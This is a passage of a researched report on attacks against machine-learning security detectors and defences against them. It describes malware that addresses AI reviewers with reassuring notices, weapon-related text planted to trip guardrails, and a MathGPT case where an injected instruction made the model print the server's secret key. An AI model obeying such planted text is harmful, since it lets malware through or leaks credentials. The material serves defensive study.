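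Google lists FRUITSHELL as "observed in operations", so attackers have used it outside the laboratory. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor in "red teaming", the practice of attacking an organisation to test its defences. The text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by attackers. Copying shows little more than that attackers thought the text was worth a few seconds' effort.

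The Hacker News (2025) reported in December on an npm package that contained a similar assurance. The package was disguised as an add-on for ESLint, a popular code-checking tool, and stole passwords and access keys from developers who installed it. Koi Security, which found the package, noticed an unused string describing the code as legitimate and tested. The string caused Koi's own scanner to flag the package, and the company said it didn't know whether the trick had fooled any other tool.

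The package had 18,988 downloads by then, but the string probably contributed little to that number. Another project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, and npm had left the package up. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), a study of 6,420 malicious packages, found that most attackers don't try to evade detection, because npm doesn't scan packages before publication and simple attacks still work.

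### Cloudflare's experiment

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' small programs ("Workers") on its servers, found scripts that contained thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, stating that the code was safe. The scripts were for proxy connections, which disguise where internet traffic comes from. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an experiment the company then ran to test whether such notices work.

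Its researchers took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. They inserted between 1 and 1,000 notices at random points in each script and asked seven language models for a verdict. Cloudflare did not name the models but described three as flagship models and four as faster, cheaper ones. They detected the following shares of the scripts:

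| Model | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Flagship 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Flagship 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty notices lowered the first cheaper model's detection rate by 23 percentage points, a drop far too large to be chance, but raised the second cheaper model's rate by 10 points. The average across all seven models barely changed, from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 notices, the average rose to 74.6% because several models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud.

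Cloudflare emphasises a different result. When notices made up less than 1% of a file, the models detected only 53.3% of scripts, compared with 67.3% of unaltered ones, and when they made up more than a quarter, the models detected about 98%. Cloudflare concluded that subtle notices work best. But a given number of notices makes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did badly on large files whether or not there were notices in them:

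| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected, no notices | Detected, 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

File size probably explains most of the supposed advantage of subtlety. The files in which notices made up less than 1% must have been disproportionately large ones, which the models mostly missed anyway. Those in which notices made up more than a quarter must have been mostly small ones, which the models nearly always caught. Among files of similar size, 20 notices never lowered detection by more than about 7 points, and that drop occurred in a group of only three scripts.

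The large files contained a few malicious lines among megabytes of ordinary library code. Some were too long for the model to process in full, and in others the model failed to detect the malicious part. Cloudflare concluded that hiding the code in a large file worked better than making false claims about it.

All 100 scripts in the experiment were malicious, so it could not show how often the models would block a harmless script whose developer had written a reassuring note to AI reviewers. The reported total of 18,400 queries also doesn't match seven models. With 23 versions of each of the 100 scripts, that total would require eight models.

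Fetterman reports that, with text of the kind found in real malware, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This figure isn't comparable with Cloudflare's averages because it covers only the most successful techniques.

### Arguments and hidden instructions

The notices in Cloudflare's scripts could have gone in any file. *ALIBI* (2026) tested comments written for the particular code under review. Its targets were language models that look for security flaws in ordinary software rather than for malware. The researchers took flaws that a model had correctly reported and added comments explaining why the code was supposedly safe.

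In one case, a program used a piece of data without checking that it existed. The added comment stated that another part of the program guaranteed that it did. The detector ran a debate between several instances of a model. The instance acting as security researcher objected that the guarantee might not always hold, but those acting as the review board called the objection speculative and accepted the comment. *ALIBI* found that tailored comments consistently suppressed correct reports across detectors with different designs. Such comments contain no instructions to the model. Programmers often write true comments of this kind, and a reviewer who ignored them all would understand the code less well.

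Researchers have also attacked phishing detectors by hiding instructions in web pages where visitors can't see them but a model reading the page's code can (*Clouding the Mirror*, 2026). The attack worked in controlled experiments, against existing detection systems and on real phishing sites. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) misled models analysing compiled programs with text found by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. Both attacks are research demonstrations, but the Check Point sample probably failed because it relied on its author's skill with words, and an automatic search removes that reliance.

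### Provoking a refusal

In June 2026, attackers began to use text with a different aim, to keep the scanner from getting a verdict. They try to trigger a guardrail, a separate safety layer that companies often put around their language models to stop the models from responding to requests about subjects such as weapons.

Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, found this in a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public software packages. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons, followed by the scrambled malicious code. Cohen gave the same file to several models:

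| Model | How Cohen ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chatbot, programming interface and coding agent | Guardrail blocked the answer every time |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Detected the malware |
| Gemini | Programming interface | Guardrail blocked the answer |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Various | Detected the malware and the planted text |

Cohen saw some of the blocked answers as they were being generated. The model had already flagged the suspicious code, and in some cases the planted text too, when the guardrail replaced its analysis with a refusal. Better training in malware analysis would not have helped, because the error was not in the model's analysis.

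A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanner treats "no answer" as "nothing found". A scanner that sends unanswered files to a person or another tool loses some time but doesn't let the malware through. The label "model design failure" therefore only partly fits. The guardrail raised a false positive, since nobody had asked for help with weapons, but that becomes a false negative only if the surrounding software has a badly written rule. Cloudflare's experiment produced a similar failure by accident when two of the flagship models, given a script with 1,000 notices, sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict.

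The same trick appeared that month in Hades, an offshoot of the Shai-Hulud campaign. According to The Hacker News (2026), Hades placed 37 malicious files in 19 packages on the Python Package Index, a public library of Python code. Zscaler, a security company, compared Hades with two other waves of the campaign and found text aimed at language-model scanners only in Hades. The security firm Socket, quoted by SC Media, said the text was "not a magical bypass" and that conventional scanning methods still caught the files, but considered the trick practical against simple systems that consult a language model first.

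According to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*, Google's threat report for the second quarter of 2026 attributes the method to a criminal group it calls UNC6780. The group pasted material on biological and nuclear weapons into the comments of its malware.

By late summer UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, was using the technique too. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script the group used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script installed a program for downloading further malware, and it contained a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), the group has previously passed targets on to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. ESET inferred the comment's purpose from its wording and presents it as an attempt. The group's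 malware had checked for human analysts' tools in other recent attacks, so the comment looks like one more precaution.

### Padding returns

Some attackers have returned to adding large amounts of text. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

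IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that phishers hide ordinary prose in their emails, such as a sportswear newsletter or an entire romance novel, in type too small for a person to notice. Sublime Security, an email security company, found such emails in real mail in 2026 and counted a few dozen distinct cases in a single week. Luke Wescott, who studied them there, told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". Graham had seen much the same trick in 2003. The hidden text contains no instructions, so this is a good-word attack aimed at a different kind of filter.

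### What carries over from added strings

These attacks have much in common with earlier ones. The attacker still controls the item being classified. Adding a comment or unused string takes almost no effort and leaves the malicious part working, just as game text left Mimikatz working. The same text can be used in many files, as the FRUITSHELL comment was. Attackers can also test their files on public models before sending them out, which gives them the kind of feedback Lowd and Meek's active attacks relied on. Once defenders know a text, it becomes evidence against the files that contain it, as random words did in spam.

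Strings added to fool a learned classifier shift its score, so an item with more evidence against it needs more of them. An injected instruction is meant to replace the model's task. If the model follows it, the verdict no longer depends on how suspicious the rest of the file is, but if the model doesn't, the instruction may make the file look worse. Text that only vouches for the code leaves the task alone and adds false evidence, as added strings do, but the model also processes its meaning and may treat it as suspicious.

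Writing such text also takes less preparation. Skylight had to decrypt part of Cylance's model and find strings that matched its table, while FRUITSHELL's comment required only plain English. But the result is less predictable. Until it retrains, a naive Bayes filter gives the same message the same score, and adding more copies of a good word can only help the attacker. A language model's answer can vary between runs, and in Cloudflare's test the same notices helped against one model and backfired against another.

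Fetterman argues that this kind of text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it. This is true of comments that openly address an AI system, which Talos looks for, but less true of comments like those in *ALIBI*, which resemble ordinary documentation. The samples Talos has collected may therefore underrepresent subtler attempts.

The possible damage is also greater. A misleading word can only make a spam filter produce a wrong score. Check Point Research noted that analysts had started connecting language models to tools, sometimes with permission to run commands on the analyst's own computer. An instruction that takes over a model with that permission could make it run harmful commands as well as let a malicious file through.

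## Failures around the model: Proofpoint, Clearview AI and PyTorch

Most of the attacks described so far exploited or corrupted what a model had learned. In other reported failures of AI systems, somebody misconfigured a server or installed the wrong package, and what the model had learned was irrelevant. A 2019 attack on the email security company Proofpoint involved both kinds of failure, combining an information leak with a weakness in what the model had learned.

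### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint sells filters that examine mail before it reaches a customer's mail server. In 2019 the researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented an attack on one of these filters at DerbyCon, a security conference. The AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019) reproduces their description of the code, which collected emails with their Proofpoint scores and used them to build a surrogate, or "copy-cat model".

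According to MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Pearce and Landers noticed that Proofpoint's Email Protection left its model's scores in message headers. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores. They picked one called "mlxlogscore", which usually lay between 1 and 999, with higher values for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order.

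Senders don't normally see the headers that a recipient's filter adds. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) points to bounce messages as the way senders could see them. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter could score the message, add the score in a header and pass the message to the customer's mail server. The server would find no such mailbox and return the message to the sender with the score still attached.

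Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores below 500. It returns a score of 310 for an advertisement and 355 after the word "asset" is added. Both versions are blocked, but the spammer has learned that adding "asset" raises this advertisement's score by 45 points.

A surrogate saves the attacker from testing every word this way. A common method is to choose the surrogate's weights θ so that its predictions come as close as possible to the collected scores:

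$$\min_\theta \sum_i \big(s_i - g_\theta(x_i)\big)^2$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the list of words in email *i*, *s*ᵢ is the score the real filter gave it, and *g* is the surrogate's prediction. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can try any number of words on it without sending an email. Lowd and Meek's most thorough attacks needed to run more than 60,000 test messages through the real filter.

Pearce and Landers searched their surrogate for words that strongly affected the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised it, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. A spammer might have guessed the effect of "unsub", but probably not that of "tyson". Pearce and Landers used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real system.

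It is less certain that emails with better scores were delivered. According to MITRE ATLAS, the emails bypassed Proofpoint's protection, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes them as "going undetected". Proofpoint replied that "mlxlogscore" was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also said that most customers had a newer engine as well, which updated its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient. An interim value can still influence the final verdict, so the reply weakens the bypass claim but does not refute it. MITRE ATLAS gives no success rate in its list of steps.

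### Surrogates against other systems

Surrogates have also worked against a malware detector whose model the attackers could not inspect, whereas Skylight had needed Cylance's actual model. Kaspersky's antivirus product measures a file's features on the user's computer and sends them to a model on the company's servers. According to MITRE ATLAS, researchers scanned a collection of malicious and harmless files with the product and trained their own models on its verdicts. They also reverse-engineered the software on their computer to find out which features it measured, which included text strings. They then altered malware until it fooled the surrogate, and most of the altered files fooled Kaspersky's model too.

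The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of MITRE ATLAS, describes similar attacks on translation services. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an imitation model on the services' translations. Inputs designed to fool that model also made Google Translate and Systran drop sentences or produce vulgar language.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, doubt that copying a translation service is worth the effort. The Berkeley group copied translation for one pair of languages, and covering every pair among more than 100 languages would mean repeating the work over 5,000 times. This is a good argument against stealing a translation service to compete with it, but not against using a surrogate for evasion, because an attacker needs to copy only the part of the system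 they want to fool.

A stronger objection from Raff and colleagues is that such copies have limited accuracy. They cite research in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the target, compared with 100% when the attacker knew everything. A 33% success rate might be enough for a spammer who can send millions of messages, but it would not satisfy an attacker who has only one chance.

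### What Proofpoint could repair

Customers can stop the leak without changing the model. Proofpoint recommended that they switch on Recipient Verification, which rejects mail to nonexistent addresses before it reaches the server that would bounce it. They could also remove the score header, which Proofpoint said would not affect detection.

The same words would still raise the score afterwards. A spammer with a mailbox behind the same filter could still send test messages and see which ones arrived, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did. Pearce and Landers had also published the scored emails with their code, so anyone could keep training surrogates on them. Retraining the filter would probably be less effective than replacing a leaked password, because a filter retrained on similar mail will probably learn similar weights.

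Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. Such updates can block a particular campaign quickly, but the company did not say how often it retrained the model that Pearce and Landers had copied. Its claim that the newer engine resists such copying is plausible, since a word list made for one recipient may not work on another. Raff and colleagues accepted that the rest of the system remained effective and concluded that no particular remedy was needed, but their source was Proofpoint's own response.

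The attack is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* describes both the leak of the filter's scores and its use for evasion, but rates only the leak. It gives a severity of 3.7 out of 10, based on a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. Under the standard formula, adding a small loss of integrity would raise the severity from "low" to "medium", at 4.8. That would have been reasonable if an attacker could use the scores to change the filter's answers, as the record's description says.

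The record lists "n/a" for the product, version and problem type. Its description limits the problem to Proofpoint Email Protection "through 2019-09-08", giving a date where a record normally has a version number. Proofpoint listed all versions as affected and marked its remedy as temporary. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison". That category is for code that compares two things wrongly, and it describes neither the exposed header nor the learned weights well. Proofpoint's response is easy to miss in a search because its title transposes two digits of the CVE number.

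### Clearview AI's open registration

In April 2020 the security firm SpiderSilk found that it could get into the private source code of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces. The code was protected by a password, but Clearview had misconfigured the server, so anyone could register as a new user, according to Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps*, which relays a report by TechCrunch.

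The code repository contained secret keys and the credentials for Clearview's cloud storage. SpiderSilk found finished and unreleased versions of the company's apps in that storage, along with about 70,000 videos from a camera in the lobby of a residential building. It also found access tokens for the company's internal Slack chats.

Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said the flaw had exposed no "personally identifiable information", search history or biometric identifiers. He described the videos as raw footage for testing a prototype camera, recorded with the building management's permission. His claim about identifiable information seems doubtful, because footage of residents in their own lobby would probably identify them.

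Clearview replaced the exposed keys. Ton-That also said the company's full forensic audit of the server had confirmed that nobody else had got in. SpiderSilk did not have to fool the face recognition model, and the *Case Studies Page* states that "No Adversarial ML techniques were used."

An intruder might have then attacked the model. The *Case Studies Page* warns that someone with access to the training data could cause any misclassification they liked, and Raff and colleagues describe the training data as exposed. Biometric Update's account of what SpiderSilk found mentions the camera footage but not training data. Corrupting a model also requires permission to change its data or code, not just read them. The stolen credentials may have given that permission, but nobody reported testing whether they did.

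### The torchtriton package

PyTorch is an open-source library for building and training neural networks. Besides stable releases, the project publishes "nightly" builds with the latest changes. On 31 December 2022, PyTorch announced that Linux users who had installed a nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer, between 25 and 30 December had also received a malicious package.

The nightly builds depended on torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own package index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can register an unused name. When pip found the name in both places, it gave PyPI priority and installed that version. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) calls this dependency confusion.

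The malicious program collected the computer's name, the username and the environment variables, which often contain passwords for other services. It also read up to 1,000 files in the user's home directory and the directory that normally holds SSH keys. It sent all this in encrypted DNS queries, except for files of 99,999 bytes or more. The program ran only if the user's code loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it had no data stolen.

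According to Wiz, the package's creator said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Outsiders can't confirm the deletion, and demonstrating the naming flaw did not require copying people's login keys.

PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. It removed the affected nightly builds, renamed its own package pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI under the new name to prevent a repeat of the attack. Users had to uninstall the old packages and download newer ones, and anyone whose keys had been sent to the attacker also had to replace them. The attack did not target a neural network's predictions, and the same method would have worked on a charting library.

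### Four questions

These cases suggest four questions for deciding whether a failure belongs to the model or to the infrastructure around it.

A component that did not run as specified is strong evidence of an infrastructure failure, because in a model design failure, by definition, every component runs as specified. Finding that every component ran as specified does little to distinguish the two, since this can also happen in an infrastructure failure. Pip gave PyPI priority because its developers had designed it that way, and Clearview's server probably followed its settings exactly, though the settings were not what the company wanted.

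Some of these incidents required more access than the ability to supply inputs. SpiderSilk needed an account on a private server, and the attacker behind the false torchtriton needed code to run on other people's computers. A spammer only needs to send email. But ordinary programming errors can also let an attacker succeed through inputs alone. Proofpoint (2020) announced such an error in its Enterprise Protection product, where an email with a malformed structure could carry a malicious attachment past the scanner. The recipient would see the same result as if an attacker had evaded a classifier, but the fault was in the code that handled the email's structure.

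Proofpoint could patch its handling of malformed emails, and MITRE's *CVE-2019-19680* lists the last unpatched versions as 8.9.22 and 8.14.2. No similar list of affected versions is possible for the words that the spam model had learned to trust. Proofpoint's *Security Advisories* classifies the malformed-email flaw as an "advisory" with a severity of 8.9 and the copied model as a "notice" with a severity of 3.7.

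Retraining a model can bring back some faults that have been repaired, but not others. A spam filter retrained on mail in which certain words are rare in spam may again treat those words as signs of legitimate mail, whereas retraining a face recognition model can't reopen registration on a server.

The table applies the questions to the cases so far, with the leak and the learned weakness at Proofpoint in separate rows.

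| Case | Did all components run as specified? | Access beyond inputs? | Would a conventional patch end it? | Could retraining bring it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-word attack on a spam filter | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Poisoning through training mail | Yes | Usually no | Partly | Yes |
| Cylance bypass | Yes | A copy of the product | Partly | Yes |
| Proofpoint: learned weakness | Yes | No | No | Yes |
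| Proofpoint: exposed scores | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clearview AI | Only by its settings | Yes | Yes | No |
| PyTorch | Yes, including pip | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers about patches and retraining distinguish the cases most clearly. Proofpoint's exposed scores belong with the infrastructure failures because a change of settings permanently stops the leak. They look like a model design failure in the first two columns because the header was a deliberate feature and an outsider could obtain it by sending mail.

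Poisoning is harder to categorize, because ordinary code can partly prevent attackers from adding to the training data, as with the limits on groups of accounts that Bursztein recommended. The *Case Studies Page* describes a malware case with a similar partial remedy. Someone made many variants of one ransomware file and uploaded them to a platform where security companies share samples. Several companies classified the variants as ransomware, even though most wouldn't run. Checking that each file runs would have kept most of the variants out of the training data, but an attacker could then upload only variants that work.

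Skylight needed a copy of Cylance's product to develop its bypass, but anyone who received the finished list of strings could have added them to malware without seeing the product. The entry for the patch is "partly" because Cylance changed the parser as well as the model, and CERT/CC still expected the remaining features to allow similar attacks.

If a language-model scanner passes a file because the model refused to answer, then by the last two questions this is an infrastructure failure. A programmer can change the rule that lets such files through, and later training won't restore it.

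### When one failure leads to the other

Real attacks can combine both kinds of failure. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of the security of systems companies use to train and deploy models, warns that a single misconfiguration can lead to stolen credentials and poisoned training data. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) likewise treats AI systems as exposed to both traditional vulnerabilities and attacks on characteristics particular to AI.

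Microsoft's security testers demonstrated such a combination on an internal Azure service. According to MITRE ATLAS, they used a valid account to enter the network, found the model file and its training data, and copied both out by conventional means. They then developed misleading inputs offline, and these worked against the live service. Better access controls would have denied the testers white-box knowledge of the model. The model would have had the same weaknesses, but the testers would have had to find them by sending queries.

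Manipulating a model can also compromise the infrastructure around it. MathGPT was a public application that asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a program for each maths problem and then ran the program. MITRE ATLAS describes a case in which a user entered an instruction to ignore the task and print the server's environment variables, which included the application's secret key for GPT-3. Another instruction made the application run an endless loop until it became unresponsive. The model's tendency to follow such instructions was a learned weakness, but it exposed the key only because the application ran the model's code where the key was readable. Isolating that code would have protected the key even if the model was still as easy to mislead.

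### Repair, responsibility and evidence

Clearview could close registration without making its face recognition any less accurate. Retraining a detector to resist manipulation often has a cost. Raff and colleagues distinguish the security of the infrastructure around a model from the robustness of the model itself, and they estimate when robustness is worth buying. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, the robust model then pays off only if

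$$z < pA$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies to spend their effort elsewhere, especially since training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as they acknowledge. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation gives

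$$z < \frac{kpA}{1 + (k-1)p}$$

For *k* = 10, the robust model is worthwhile at any accuracy above about 86.3%. A malware detector could easily be in this position, since one missed attack can do far more damage than one false alarm. Raff and colleagues make an exception for Cylance. Because anyone could buy the product and study it, they consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case.

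The kind of failure also affects who can be held responsible. Clearview configured its own server and could repair it alone. The person who uploaded the false torchtriton is responsible for taking the data, but PyTorch could have reserved the name on PyPI beforehand, and pip's developers had chosen a priority order that made the substitution possible. Proofpoint recommended Recipient Verification as best practice, so a customer who left it off shares some responsibility for the leak. But that customer could not change the model's weights, so treating the whole case as a configuration error would leave nobody responsible for the weakness the model had learned.

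It is reasonable to judge a vendor by whether it tested its detector against known attacks, told customers about the detector's limits and gave them other layers of protection. Blaming the vendor for every learned weakness would be unfair, because every detector makes some errors.

Investigators need different evidence for each kind of failure. PyTorch published a digital fingerprint of the malicious program and a command users could run to check whether the program was on their computer. For a server like Clearview's, logs can show which accounts someone created and what those accounts downloaded, if the company kept the logs and the intruder did not alter them.

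Investigators can learn little about an evasion from such logs, which show only an ordinary message or file receiving an ordinary verdict. They need the item itself and the exact model version and threshold used at the time, so that they can remove the suspicious text and score the item again. If the verdict changes, the text was responsible. Frequent updates make this harder, because a message that got through in the morning may receive a different score by the afternoon. If a company retrains its detector without keeping the old version, it loses the main evidence of what went wrong.

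The Cylance case shows how a wrong diagnosis can suggest the wrong repair. The *Case Studies Page*, like some of the press coverage, attributes the failure to the exceptions that could override the main model, although most of the evidence suggests that the main model was at fault. If the exceptions had caused the failure, Cylance could have deleted one of them and left the main model unchanged.

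An investigator who suspects poisoning also needs the training data and a record of where each item came from. Raff and colleagues propose adding a cryptographic signature to every item and its label, so that any later change to either can be detected. This would expose an intruder who altered stored data, but not the attacks that Nelson and colleagues tested on SpamBayes, because those don't change any item after it is signed. To detect those attacks, the investigator has to retrain the filter without the suspect messages and see whether the legitimate mail gets through again.

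## Defences against added harmless content

The good words that spammers added to their messages and the game text that Skylight added to Mimikatz both worked because each detector combined all its evidence into one score. Harmless features, which are easy to add, could therefore cancel harmful ones. Some defences stop this cancelling. Others train the detector on items padded with harmless content or make it harder for attackers to learn what to add. Most of these defences make the detector worse at classifying ordinary items, so their value depends on how common attacks are.

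### Judging the parts of a message separately

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, borrowed a method from drug research. A drug molecule can take several shapes, and it works if any one of them binds to the target. In multiple-instance learning, the training labels apply to whole "bags" of instances, and a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. Jorgensen and colleagues treated each email as a bag and its parts as the instances:

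$$P(\text{spam} \mid \text{email}) = 1 - \prod_j \big(1 - P(\text{spam} \mid \text{part}_j)\big)$$

Suppose one part of an email is an advertisement with a spam probability of 0.95, and the other is a block of good words with a probability of 0.02. The whole email then has a probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.95. The second part can't bring the total below 0.95, however low its own probability is.

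The difficulty is separating the advertisement from the padding. The simplest method cuts the message in half, which works if the spammer put all the good words at one end. Another method groups the words by whether they are typical of spam, typical of ham or neutral, so the spammer's good words end up in the ham group wherever they appear in the message.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested these filters on 36,674 messages from a public 2006 collection, always training on older mail and testing on newer mail. They added up to 500 good words to a random half of the spam. They set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam, and measured how much of the spam it caught:

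| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Multiple-instance, cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Multiple-instance, sorted by word type | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Half of the spam had no padding, so the 50% result for naive Bayes means it missed nearly all the padded messages. The filter that sorted words by type probably caught about 89% of them.

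A spammer can spread good words throughout a message to defeat the filter that cuts messages in half. When Jorgensen and colleagues put three good words before and after every six words of the original message, that filter caught only 50.6% of the spam.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew which 500 words the filters used and added all the good ones to every spam message. The ordinary filters then caught less than 6% of the spam. The filter that sorted words by type caught 74%, but only 77% of the messages it blocked were spam, and Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. A version that looked only at the spammy words was immune to padding but never caught more than 76% of the spam. The similarity between 74% and 76% suggests that the attacker had made the other two groups of words useless without affecting the spammy group.

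### Scores that cannot fall

A monotonic classifier is built so that adding content can never lower an item's maliciousness score. If *S* is the set of features in the item and *f* is the score, the condition is

$$f(S \cup T) \ge f(S) \quad \text{for every set } T \text{ of added features}$$

If adding content can never lower a detector's score, an item above the threshold stays above it whatever the attacker adds. A detector that adds up one weight per feature has this property if none of its weights is negative. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) achieved this in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* by resetting every negative weight to zero after each training step. Harmless features still help to set the threshold during training, but they don't affect a new item's score.

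In the invented spam filter from the first section, "refinance" had a weight of 3.0, "free" 1.1 and "meeting" −2.3. With a threshold of 2, and assuming that the other weights stay the same when the weight of "meeting" becomes zero, the filter gives these results:

| Message | Ordinary filter | Monotonic filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spam with "free" and "refinance" | 4.1, blocked | 4.1, blocked |
| The same spam with "meeting" added | 1.8, let through | 4.1, blocked |
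| A banker's invitation with "free", "refinance" and "meeting" | 1.8, let through | 4.1, blocked |
| Spam with "free" and "ref1nance" | 1.1, let through | 1.1, let through |

The monotonic filter blocks the padded spam, but it also blocks the banker's invitation. The invitation contains everything the filter counts against the original spam, so the filter can't let the invitation through without letting that spam through too. The filter also doesn't stop the last message, in which the spammer disguised a word instead of adding one.

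Fleshman and colleagues tested monotonic versions of two spam filters and two malware detectors. One detector, MalConv, was a neural network that read a file's raw bytes, and the other looked for particular six-byte sequences. Both detectors were trained on 2 million Windows files. The attacker knew everything about each model but could only add content, either in an unused section of the malware file or as extra words in the spam.

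| Detector | Evaded: ordinary | Evaded: monotonic | Accuracy without attack: ordinary | Accuracy without attack: monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 mail | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

Very little padding was enough to evade the ordinary models. Adding 41 byte sequences got every malicious file past the second malware detector, and adding seven or four words got spam past the filters.

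The 0.6% of files that still evaded the monotonic MalConv exposed an oversight in how it handles padding. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special padding value. Malware files tended to be smaller than harmless ones in the training data, so the network had learned to treat this value as slightly malicious. Adding a section to a file displaced some of the padding, which made the file look less malicious to the network. Random bytes had the same effect as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggested preventing the padding value from influencing the score.

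For the malware detectors, most of the lost accuracy came from missed malware. The monotonic MalConv caught 88.8% of malware, down from 97.2%, while the share of its alarms that were correct hardly changed. Fleshman and colleagues argue that this trade-off suits security products, whose makers usually prefer a missed threat to a false alarm.

The spam filters let more spam through and blocked more legitimate mail. By rough calculation from the published figures, the share of legitimate mail that the 2007 filter blocked rose from under 1% to about 7%. Few people would accept that rate in an email service. A higher threshold would block less legitimate mail but let more spam through.

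Fleshman and colleagues say their 2006 filter outperforms Jorgensen and colleagues' best filter against a fully informed attacker. It caught 82% of spam, while the older filter caught 74%, and a larger share of the messages it blocked were spam. But it used 10,000 words as features and the older filter used only 500, so the monotonic design may not account for the whole difference.

### Features that attackers can lower

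A monotonic classifier, which never lowers its score when a feature rises, protects a detector only if the attacker cannot lower the features it uses. Suppose one feature is the share of a file's bytes that have a suspicious value. In a malicious file with 300 such bytes out of 1,000, the share is 30%. If the attacker adds 2,000 ordinary bytes, the share falls to 10%, and the classifier may give the file a lower score.

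Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a detector resists a given set of changes if those changes can never lower any feature and the classifier is monotonic. They also prove the converse: any detector that resists those changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier with suitably transformed features. Monotonicity therefore applies to every detector of this kind, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find features that also detect malware well.

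Their experiments show how much the choice of features matters. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows files that each detector had caught. They used two feature sets: the popular EMBER set, which has several thousand features, and a set of 40 they had picked by hand. An attacker without the malware's source code would struggle to reduce the value of any of the 40, such as the number of functions a program imports. The table also gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one.

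| Features | Model | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| 40 picked by hand | Ordinary neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 picked by hand | Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 picked by hand | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |

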